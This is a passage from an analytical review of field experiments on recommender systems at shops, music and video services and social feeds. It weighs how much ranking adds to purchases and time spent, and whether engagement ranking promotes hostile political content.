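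This method put the causal click rate at 2.6%, against 9.6% from a simple count, so nearly three-quarters of the clicks would have happened anyway. The simple count overstated the effect by a factor of two to five, depending on the category. In the version published in 2018, Sharma and colleagues therefore say that 50% to 80% of the traffic would have occurred without recommendations. The agreement between the two methods gives more reason to trust the methods than the data, because both used the same toolbar logs.

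### Experiments that hide the recommendations

A shop can measure how many clicks and sales its recommendations cause by hiding them from some visitors at random. Sharma and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Belluf and others in which a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users did this for a month. People who saw recommendations viewed 5% to 9% more pages, a range that includes the 8% estimated for Amazon.

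They also describe a 2009 study by Jannach and Hegelich of 155,000 customers of a mobile games platform. Personalised recommendations produced significantly more clicks and downloads than unpersonalised ones, and may have raised sales by as much as 3.6%. The sales figure is weaker evidence than the rest of the study because it comes from a comparison with an earlier period without recommendations, and anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed.

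The most detailed experiment is in Wan, Kumar and Li's *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* For nine weeks in 2015, a mid-sized American retailer that sold mostly in physical stores showed half of its website's visitors four similar products beside each item, and showed the other half the same pages without them. Wan and colleagues divided the visits into 573,665 shopping trips. A trip was everything one visitor looked at within one type of product, such as women's skirts, until the visitor bought something or the data ended.

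| Per shopping trip | Recommendations hidden | Recommendations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Trips ending in a purchase | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| All pages viewed | 5.22 | 5.27 |
| Product pages viewed | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Pages of recommended products viewed | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Category pages viewed | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| Search result pages viewed | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Recommendations led to one extra purchase per thousand trips, an increase of about 2% that was only just statistically significant. Visitors opened 9% more product pages but only 1% more pages in total, because they spent less time on category lists and search results. Recommendations mostly replaced other ways of navigating the shop.

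The fourth row is a direct check on Sharma and colleagues' results. The retailer's software still chose four products for visitors who couldn't see the recommendations, so Wan and colleagues could count how often those visitors reached the same products unaided. They did so 0.21 times per trip, compared with 0.36 times when the recommendations were visible, so about 58% of the views would have happened anyway. This percentage measures something slightly different from the share of clicks, because visitors who saw the recommendations also reached some of these products by other routes. But it comes from a proper experiment and falls within the 50% to 80% range.

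The retailer's software based its recommendations mostly on how often people viewed two products in the same session, and much less on whether they bought them. People who saw recommendations bought items 40 cents cheaper on average than people who didn't, in a shop where the typical product they looked at cost about $39, so revenue probably rose by less than the number of purchases did.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that recommendations helped people find products that suited them better. The evidence for this is weaker than the price result, because they measure how well a product suits a shopper with the same co-viewing score that the software uses to choose its recommendations. People who see the recommendations are therefore almost bound to end up with higher-scoring products. The conclusion still held when they recalculated the scores using only visitors who had seen no recommendations.

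We can learn little from their experiment about add-on sales, such as a belt with the skirt, because the software recommended only products of the same type. When products are of the same type, a recommendation can raise one item's sales a lot and the shop's total sales very little. Wan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kumar and Hosanagar in which adding a link to a competing product raised that product's sales by 24.5%. The page carrying the link got 7% more views, but its own product sold 8.5% less per view. Suppose a shop sells 100 of one shirt a day from 1,000 views, and 20 of a rival shirt. With a link to the rival on the first shirt's page, the shop would sell about 98 of the first and 25 of the second, which is about 2% more shirts in total.

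### Personalised rankings against bestseller lists

On a shop's category pages, a recommender usually decides the order of the products, and the popularity baseline is a bestseller list. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report an unusually long test against this baseline at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer that employs Zuber. From January 2020 to December 2021, 9 million customers saw either rankings based on their browsing history or a bestseller ranking.

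The 50 most popular dining chairs would have filled the top of the bestseller list, but on personalised pages their median position was 74, which is on the second page. Personalisation moved products from smaller sellers up by a median of 241 places. Netflix's holdback experiment showed a similar but much smaller shift away from the biggest hits.

Personalisation raised revenue for Wayfair and its sellers. It also made customers 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

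Returns went down, whereas the addiction claim predicts that they should go up. Returns are an imperfect measure of regret, since sending back chairs is a nuisance and many people will keep mediocre ones. But that was equally true for customers who saw the bestsellers, so it can't easily explain the difference. Repeat purchases are more ambiguous. A sceptic could read them as overbuying, but someone who buys two chairs, likes them and comes back for four more would look the same in the data.

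In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used a randomised experiment to study a large online retailer's switch from bestseller rankings to personalised ones. Personalisation made people search more and buy more. They also inferred from the rankings what the retailer was trying to maximise, and found that it gave some weight to its own profit but that shoppers still gained substantially.

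This second finding and Korganbekova and Zuber's estimates of what happens when a shop has less data about its customers both depend on a model of how people shop. In their simulation, a privacy rule that deletes browsing history after seven days of inactivity cuts the accuracy of Wayfair's predictions by nearly half and reduces the benefit to consumers from $25 to $18. The simulated shoppers know how much they like whatever is visible on the ranking page, and learn the rest by clicking. None of them buys on impulse and regrets it, so the model can show that better predictions save people effort but can't detect manipulation. The figures for returns come from real customers, so they don't have this problem.

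### Why the sizes differ

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which stopped using personal data to choose what some shoppers saw on its home page. Engagement and sales there fell far more than in any of the experiments above. Korganbekova and Zuber point out that the test lasted only seven hours, too short to show long-term consequences.

The effect of recommendations depends heavily on the page where they appear. A shopper who has opened the page for a particular skirt has already shown what they want, so recommending four similar skirts adds little. When a shopper has just opened the home page, the shop doesn't yet know what they want that day. Without personal data, it must guess from what is popular with everybody, and in a catalogue of millions of products the guess will usually be wrong.

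The measured effect of recommendations also depends on whether people can find the product another way, and whether the researchers count those who do. For example, a hypothetical shop makes 100 sales an hour, 10 of them through home page recommendations. It stops using personal data, and home page sales fall from 10 to 3. If 5 of the 7 lost customers buy through the search box instead, the home page has lost 70% of its sales but the shop has lost only 2%. The length of the experiment matters too. Some customers may not have gone looking within a few hours, but after two years they will have learned to, and some will have left for another shop.

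The comparison group also affects the result. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, visitors who saw no recommendations could still use the rest of a well-organised website. Wayfair's control group saw bestsellers, which are already decent recommendations. Both experiments therefore measured only the gap between the recommender and a reasonable alternative. The same recommender would show a larger effect if it were tested against a badly chosen home page.

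A field experiment at the travel site Expedia helps explain why even prominent recommendations often add few sales. *The Power of Rankings* found that a hotel's position on the page affected whether people looked at it but, once they had looked, made no difference to whether they booked. A high ranking can therefore get customers to look at a product, but whether they then buy it depends on its price and quality.

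### Amazon's own offers and its assistant

A shop, like Netflix, can have reasons unrelated to the customer for recommending one item over another. Greminger finds in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* that cheaper and better products gain the most demand from a higher position. Ranking them first should therefore increase the number of sales and benefit shoppers, but it may reduce the shop's revenue.

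Amazon has a further conflict of interest because it competes with the outside sellers on its site and might prefer to recommend products it sells itself. According to McKinsey, Amazon acted as a traditional retailer in only 35% of its transactions in 2013 (this is separate from the famous 35% figure). The rest involved outside sellers, who pay Amazon for access to its customers.

Economists tracked Amazon's "Frequently bought together" suggestions for more than 6.7 million products, along with prices and sales, in five rounds typically ten days apart. They found that Amazon recommended a product less when its own offer had sold out but an outside seller still offered it on the same page. A neutral recommender should keep recommending the product about as often, because it is still available and goes just as well with whatever people buy alongside it. They also found that steering customers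 towards Amazon's own offers in this way lowered the quality of its recommendations.

This is better evidence of self-preferencing than anything available for Netflix, since the product stays the same and only the seller changes. Some of the preference could still be innocent, because an outside seller may deliver more slowly or have worse service, and a recommender designed to improve the whole purchase could reasonably take that into account. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that in 2013 and 2014 the pages for Amazon's own line of products carried no recommendations, so shoppers on those pages did not see rival products listed beside Amazon's.

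This kind of steering harms shoppers by leading them to buy a slightly worse match or a more expensive one. It doesn't make them shop more, and if it makes the recommendations worse, it should make them shop less.

Amazon now also recommends products through an AI assistant that answers shoppers' questions. MerchantSpring, a company that serves online sellers, claims in *The Third Shelf* that about 40% of the products the assistant recommended were missing from the ordinary results page. Sponsored products made up 14% of its picks, compared with 20.7% of ordinary search results. MerchantSpring presents the assistant as a way for brands to reach customers they otherwise couldn't. But a shopper who buys an unfamiliar kettle on the assistant's advice would probably have bought some kettle anyway, so the assistant may bring a brand new customers without adding much to total sales. Amazon could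 measure the assistant's effect by hiding it from a random group of shoppers and comparing their total purchases and returns with those of other shoppers. Without such a test, figures about the assistant are no better a guide to its effect than the 35% figure was.

### Buying more and staying longer

Amazon's recommender is a good test of whether optimisation makes such systems irresistible, because it has had more than 25 years of development and one of the largest records of purchases in the world. Halfway through that period, recommendations caused about one in twelve visits to Amazon's product pages, according to the best available estimate. Experiments at other shops point to effects of similar size or smaller. This is strong evidence against the idea that optimising for a commercial measure automatically gives a system great power over what people do.

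These experiments are weaker evidence about whether recommenders' power keeps growing, because none of them follows one shop through several generations of its recommender, as Netflix's holdbacks could. There is a hint in Korganbekova and Zuber's simulation, where shoppers and small sellers lost a good deal when Wayfair's predictions became much less accurate, while the company's immediate profit changed relatively little. If that is typical, the gains from better prediction go largely to shoppers and small sellers rather than to the firm.

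Shops are a poor test of whether recommenders hook people, because they aren't trying to increase the time people spend. A shop does well when a customer finds the right lamp in two minutes and leaves. Wan and colleagues' recommendations succeeded partly by saving people from going through the category pages. A system rewarded for minutes on the site would have had no reason to do that. A recommender that is bad at keeping people in a shop might be very good at keeping them on a video feed if its owners trained it for that.

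Shoppers also have far more time than viewers to reconsider. The median Wayfair customer looking at dining chairs came back after eight days, which is plenty of time for the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model to reject an impulsive choice.

The finding that three-quarters of clicks would have happened anyway doesn't transfer directly to feeds either. The share is high on Amazon because people arrive wanting something and can search for it. People who open TikTok usually have no particular video in mind, and they would have looked for few of the videos they see. A feed's recommendations could therefore cause nearly all the choices people make there. But they may not add much to total screen time, since the same person might otherwise have spent the evening on another app.

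Averages could also hide a small group of people who are badly affected. An increase of one purchase per thousand shopping trips might come from everyone buying slightly more, or from a few compulsive shoppers buying a lot more. Wan and colleagues' averages are consistent with either. Wayfair's lower return rate makes compulsive buying a less likely explanation for furniture, but some compulsive buyers keep everything they order.

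## Music, video and social feeds: how much time ranking adds

On music services and short-video feeds, the next item is free, lasts a few minutes and often plays automatically, and the supply is practically endless. If ranking affects people's time more anywhere than it did at Netflix or in shops, it should do so on these services.

People use Facebook and Instagram much less when researchers turn off the ranking. But on feeds that already have a good recommender, each published improvement typically adds less than 1% to the time people spend, much as at Netflix.

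### Podcasts and playlists

The largest percentage increase comes from Spotify's early attempts to interest music listeners in podcasts. In spring 2019, Spotify put a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen of 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network chose the shelf's ten podcasts, based mainly on their music listening. The rest, as a control, saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9% over two weeks.

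In absolute terms, streams per user rose from 0.077 to about 0.099, or 22 extra streams per thousand people. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, while people who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer. The shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the recommender had little chance to keep anyone listening. Because the experiment counted podcast streams, we can't tell from it whether people spent more time on Spotify or just listened to less music.

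Personalisation also made each person's listening narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy,

variety = −Σ s × ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's streams that goes to each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only true crime scores 0, and someone who divides their streams equally between true crime and comedy scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average variety was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. That comparison is imperfect because the two shelves attracted different people, but an estimate for those who would have listened either way also shows a drop. Listeners meanwhile became more different from one another, and listening spread beyond the biggest podcasts, as viewing did in Netflix's holdback experiment.

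The narrowing could cost Spotify money. An earlier study of its users, which Holtz and colleagues cite, found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. If variety is the cause, a recommender that maximises short-term streams may eventually lose subscribers.

There is little sign that the recommendations permanently changed people's tastes. During the test, people with the personalised shelf also played about 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, so the shelf did affect what they looked for. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared.

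In a newer experiment, Spotify tried to leave out recommendations that change nothing. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict two things for each listener and item: the chance of a play soon after a recommendation, and the chance that the listener would play the item within two days without one. The second prediction uses data from a random group from whom Spotify withholds recommendations. Because the two predictions cover different periods, subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of the recommendation. The team instead set a threshold for each, so that Spotify recommends an item only if a play is likely with the recommendation and unlikely without it.

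In a two-week test on millions of users, adding the second threshold cut the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Time spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%). Vlontzos and colleagues conclude that about 93% of the original recommendations reached people who would not have discovered the content otherwise.

This doesn't follow, because Spotify set the thresholds to meet a target for reducing recommendations. The 7% is therefore partly its own choice, and a stricter threshold might have removed 15% with little loss. Many of the remaining recommendations presumably led to no play, so they added nothing either. The result suggests that Spotify's home screen differs from an Amazon product page, where about three-quarters of the clicks would have happened anyway, but it doesn't give a comparable figure for Spotify.

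Improvements to systems already in use have had much smaller effects than the podcast shelf. A new way of training Spotify's playlist ranker raised minutes played by 0.50% and cut skips by 0.61%, according to *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026). These gains are of the same order of magnitude as the gain from the current ranker, which Spotify had rebuilt from scratch. At NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese service, an extra source of candidate recommendations increased song listening time by 1.0% per session and podcast listening time by 1.6% (*Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation*, 2026).

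### What YouTube counts as a win

YouTube has published several tests of reinforcement learning. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained one of the site's candidate generators to maximise a reward collected over the following 4 to 10 hours. They then tested three improvements in turn:

- Adding some randomness to the recommendations and learning from the results raised watch time by 0.07%.
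- Correcting for the fact that the system learns only from videos that earlier versions chose to show had no significant effect on watch time, but people watched 0.53% more videos.
- Adapting that correction to a page that shows many videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%, while people watched 0.16% fewer videos.

The number of videos watched is evidently a poor guide to enjoyment. Chen and colleagues take the increase in the middle test as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. But people watched fewer videos in the last test, their biggest success, so the same reasoning would imply that it made people enjoy themselves less.

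Adding the three results together would also be a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that YouTube tested each change against a system that already included the earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test in which YouTube replaced its ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over a period of days. Sessions had consistently more engagement time than under the existing ranker, which YouTube had already optimised heavily.

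By 2024 the target was a measure of long-term satisfaction. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a ranker that takes into account what viewers would do if they ignored its suggestions. Its score for a video is roughly

score = P(click) × (value if the viewer clicks − value if the viewer leaves the page)

Leaving has a value because the viewer may find something good on the home page or through search. Suppose leaving is worth 6, video A is worth 8 and has a 50% chance of a click, and video B is worth 12 and has a 30% chance. If the ranker ignored the value of leaving, A would score 4.0 and B 3.6. If it subtracted that value from each video's worth, B would rank first, with 1.8 to A's 1.0, because a click on A gives the viewer only 2 more than leaving would, while a click on B gives 6 more.

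When the team set the value of leaving to zero, the contribution of the recommendations beside the video rose by 0.2%, but the site-wide total fell by 0.46%. Maximising engagement with one part of YouTube reduced engagement with other parts, as Netflix had found with its rows. The ranker's first version raised the satisfaction measure by 0.21%, and a better model of how people click added 0.66%.

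### Kuaishou and the length of a visit

According to *SWIM* (2026), the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of more than two hours a day on it. Kuaishou's engineers have tried to shorten the time before a user opens the app again, which is what critics fear (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*).

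Each time someone's phone requests more videos, Kuaishou's models predict the main things the person might do with each candidate, such as watching it for a long time, liking it or forwarding it. The reinforcement learning system then chooses eight weights for combining these predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. At X people set such weights by hand. At Kuaishou the system learns to set them for each user and request so as to minimise

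T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where each T is the gap between one visit and the next, and γ is 0.95. It also gets some credit for immediate watch time and interactions, because the gaps alone are too slow and noisy a signal.

Cai and colleagues compared this system with an automatic search for good weights that did not use reinforcement learning. After 100 days, users were opening the app 0.45% more often, there were 0.2% more daily users, and the next-day return rate was 0.053% higher. With a 0.45% increase, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time about every three weeks.

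This planning system was rewarded for bringing people back and had months to learn from hundreds of millions of people. It had a real but small effect. It could change only eight weights, and the system it was compared with was already well tuned.

Newer tests give similar figures. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that generates recommendations directly, replacing Kuaishou's chain of models. *SWIM* improves how the app picks the best of about 70 lists of videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gives the Brazilian version of the app separate modules for watch time, sharing and new content. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains Pinterest's recommender to favour images that people will save and come back to.

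| Test | Length | Time spent | Retention or number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report*, main app | 1 week | +0.54% | +0.05% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, Lite app | 1 week | +1.24% | +0.08% |
| *SWIM* | 1 week | +0.35% | +0.05% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | 1 week | +0.37% | +0.19% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | 2 months | +0.39% | no significant change |

For a user who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou, 0.35% is 25 seconds. Ten improvements of that size would add about four minutes a day if none of them overlapped.

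Almost all of OneRec's gain came from a reward model, which scores the generated videos and keeps the best. Adding it increased the rise in time spent on Kuaishou's main app from 0.01% with the new model alone to 0.54%.

Engineers at Kuaishou regard a 0.1% increase in time spent in the app, or a 0.01% increase in retention, as significant. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) calls a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and equates it with millions of additional active users. That looks like an exaggeration, since 0.02% of 400 million users is 80,000.

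Published tests are also mostly the successful ones. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that most changes to a mature recommender have almost no effect on long-term engagement or reduce it. The change it tested raised the number of daily users by 0.069%.

Ranking could still account for much of the two hours. A test of an update compares one highly optimised feed with another, so it doesn't measure how long people would stay on an unranked feed.

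### Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first

The best test of how much time ranking adds took place during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them.

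Political content and content from untrustworthy sources also increased in their feeds on both platforms. On Facebook, the increases were about 15% and 69%, and participants saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues still found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

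Order matters so much on these platforms because people stop long before the end. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan cites Instagram's own 2016 figure that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feed. If the posts someone cares about are in the other 70%, they will find Instagram duller and close it sooner.

The drop in time spent therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm exploits people's weaknesses or sorts content usefully. Either could explain why people spend less time on a chronological feed. A supermarket that arranged its goods by delivery date would also lose customers, but that wouldn't show that its normal layout was addictive.

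The experiment is also limited as evidence about attitudes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the experiment could not detect indirect effects, such as an algorithm changing what people choose to post. Everyone else on Facebook was still writing for the ranked feed. Switching an algorithm off also may not undo its earlier effects. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers raised this possibility in a later experiment on X.

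### When a week is too short

Many tests of updates lasted only a week or two, which is too short to catch slow effects. In *HGenPush* (2026), a better system for choosing Kuaishou's push notifications raised the number of daily users by 0.181% and time in the app by 0.148%. A good notification gets someone to open the app the same day, but any annoyance would build up more slowly, until the person ignored the notifications or turned them off.

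Damage to the supply of videos also appears slowly. When Kuaishou tested the successor to OneRec, engagement rose, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the Lite version (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025)). A feed that shows fewer new videos collects less data on which ones are good, and gives people less reason to make them. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), researchers restricted groups of users to smaller catalogues. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the cut, and the harm grew over time. A one-week test would capture the extra minutes from proven videos but miss most of this harm.

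Benefits can also arrive late. The gains in Cai and colleagues' experiment rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100. Spotify found that when it chose podcasts by how many days people would listen over the next two months, it mostly picked different shows from those most likely to be played immediately (*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023)).

Another complication is that recommenders learn from the experiments themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video app that altered recommendations by only 0.25%. The effects spread to categories that often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment, and people played a larger share of the videos the app recommended. The likely reason is that the new data helped the system match videos to people. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video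 recommender doesn't control, did not change, so people had not simply become more attached to the app.

### From clicks to surveys

YouTube has repeatedly changed its objective because the old one stopped serving the company. Switching from clicks to watch time in 2012 dealt with misleading thumbnails, but not with videos that people finish and regret watching. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that by 2019, after a series of scandals, YouTube had two new internal measures. One covered all the time people spent on the site. The other was meant to count only good-quality time, which YouTube was still defining.

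Surveys offer one way to decide, since they ask people what they thought of a video. Only some users answer, so a model has to predict what the others would have said. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* uses such predictions to count satisfied daily users, meaning people predicted to have had a satisfactory experience that day. The count is still a proxy, but it at least approximates users' opinions.

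It is hard to know how much weight YouTube gives these opinions. *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a page by OutlierKit, a firm that sells tools to video makers, reports that YouTube said in September 2026 that no signal has the same fixed weight for everyone. That may well be true, but outsiders still can't check whether satisfaction outranks watch time when the two conflict.

Firms with excellent data have evidently concluded that this week's clicks and minutes are not worth maximising for their own sake. That counts against the simplest version of the prediction, in which a company maximises a single measure. But much of what firms now optimise is still engagement, measured over a longer period. Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects satisfaction, and they value it because it increases the number of daily users. Optimising over a longer period protects people from recommendations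 that drive them away, but not from a habit they would like to break.

### Three comparisons that give three different answers

As in the shop experiments, the size of "the effect of the algorithm" depends heavily on the comparison. On a hypothetical app, people spend 60 minutes a day with an unranked feed, 80 with a list of what is popular, 100 with the current recommender and 100.4 after its next update. Ranking adds 67% over the unranked feed, personalisation adds 25% over the popularity list, and the update adds 0.4%. It would be a mistake to use the 0.4% as evidence that ranking hardly matters, or the 67% to predict the effect of next year's model.

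The table groups the main results by the systems compared. Each figure is the better system's gain over the alternative, so the 16% Netflix would lose with random titles appears as a 19% gain.

| Compared with | Service and measure | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or no recommendations | Facebook and Instagram, time spent | substantial | Guess and colleagues |
| | Netflix, days with a play (simulated, random titles) | 19% | Zielnicki and colleagues |
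| | American retailer, shopping trips with a purchase | 2% | Wan and colleagues |
| A simple method | Spotify, podcast streams (favourites of similar people) | 29% | Holtz and colleagues |
| | Netflix, days with a play (simulated, same popular titles for all) | 14% | Zielnicki and colleagues |
| | Netflix, days with a play (simulated, matrix factorisation) | 4% | Zielnicki and colleagues |
| The previous system | YouTube, watch time | 0–0.85% | Chen and colleagues |
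| | Spotify playlists, minutes played | 0.50% | *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* |
| | Netflix, hours viewed (60 days of updates) | 0.37% | *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* |
| | Kuaishou, time in the app | 0.35% | *SWIM* |

Even within one group, a larger percentage increase can add less time. If a podcast stream lasts half an hour, Spotify's 29% increase adds about 40 seconds per user over two weeks, because hardly anyone in the test listened to podcasts. Kuaishou's 0.35% increase adds about six minutes per user over the same period, because users already spent two hours a day on the app.

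## Whether ranking by engagement selects harmful content

Time spent measures how much people use a feed, but not what they see there. A ranking that adds only a minute a day could still fill the whole session with worse material. Whether that happens is a separate question from whether the material then changes people.

The best evidence concerns politics on social media. On Twitter, now X, a feed ranked by engagement showed users angrier and more hostile posts than a feed that put the newest posts first. Hostile posts make people feel slightly colder towards their political opponents. Studies of YouTube since 2019 have found little sign that its recommendations push viewers to extremes.

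### Anger on Twitter

In February 2023, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the ten that Twitter's engagement ranking put at the top of the user's home page, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order on the author's emotions, their own emotions when reading them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

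The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, +0.47 means the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

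The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (+0.24 for each). They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test whether people come back.

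The last row is the strongest evidence against engagement ranking. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Yet users rated its tweets barely better than the newest ones, and rated its political tweets worse.

Ranking tweets by what users say they want would not entirely solve the problem. The researchers re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own ratings, and the top ten became less angry and less hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell much further.

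The comparison is flawed because the ranked timeline could include strangers' tweets and the newest-first one could not. Some of the extra anger may therefore come from the larger pool of tweets rather than the ranking. We also don't know whether the popularity baseline, a list of the day's most popular tweets, would have contained just as much anger.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a later study that also found engagement ranking amplifies toxic and moralised political content. A simple redesign reduced this amplification without making the platform less enjoyable.

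But engagement ranking promotes entertainment as well as politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred X users in 2023. The ranked feed had more posts from entertainment accounts (52% against 42%) and political activists (27% against 22%), and fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). The biggest change was therefore from news to entertainment, which is bad for keeping voters informed but hardly toxic.

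### What hostile posts do to readers

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile posts people saw on X, without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each user's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and about a tenth of the posts people saw did.

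The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024 with 1,256 users. After three normal days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added more for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Users who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

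In short surveys inside the feed, participants' anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. These emotional differences had gone by the end of the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The confidence intervals come close to zero. The two effects were about the same size, which is odd because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more. The added posts agreed with the user's own politics, which may have made their effect stronger. The experiment may also have been too small to measure either effect well.

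The experiment also tested posts rather than X's ranking, so it can't be used to estimate how many hostile posts the ranking adds. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. On that evidence, engagement ranking would promote political posts in general, and hostile ones mainly because they are political, which is a milder conclusion than the Twitter ratings suggest.

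Moving hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But engineers at Kuaishou care about changes of 0.1% in time spent, and an experiment with 1,256 people is far too small to detect those. Platforms might therefore still lose some engagement if they dropped such posts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested five less divisive rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Another replaced political posts with posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

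On average, these rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The gap has widened in the United States by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of widening. The effect on the study's index of polarisation was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

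Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So X could apparently have made its feed slightly less divisive and still increased use. If its ranking was selecting hostile posts, they weren't the best possible way to keep people on X.

However, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Content that is good for political relations can still be unpleasant to read. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing the ranking everywhere might have a larger effect.

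### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some users had to switch feeds, while others kept the one they already had.

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their political views detectably, which matches the result of the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected partisanship, hostility between the parties or well-being.

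The asymmetry probably arises because people who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and would still see those accounts' posts after switching it off. If so, experiments that switch a ranking off will underestimate its influence. The newest-first timeline in the Twitter study isn't fully neutral either, because past recommendations helped determine whom people followed.

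Only about 1,200 people were in the half of the experiment that showed an effect. They had all opted out of the ranked feed beforehand, and people who do that may react to it differently. Whether a move to the right is harmful also depends on one's politics. The result is evidence that a ranking can change opinions, which is worrying if a few companies control the rankings, but it doesn't show that optimising engagement makes opinions worse. The effect may not come from optimising engagement, since X's owner could have had other aims. But an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

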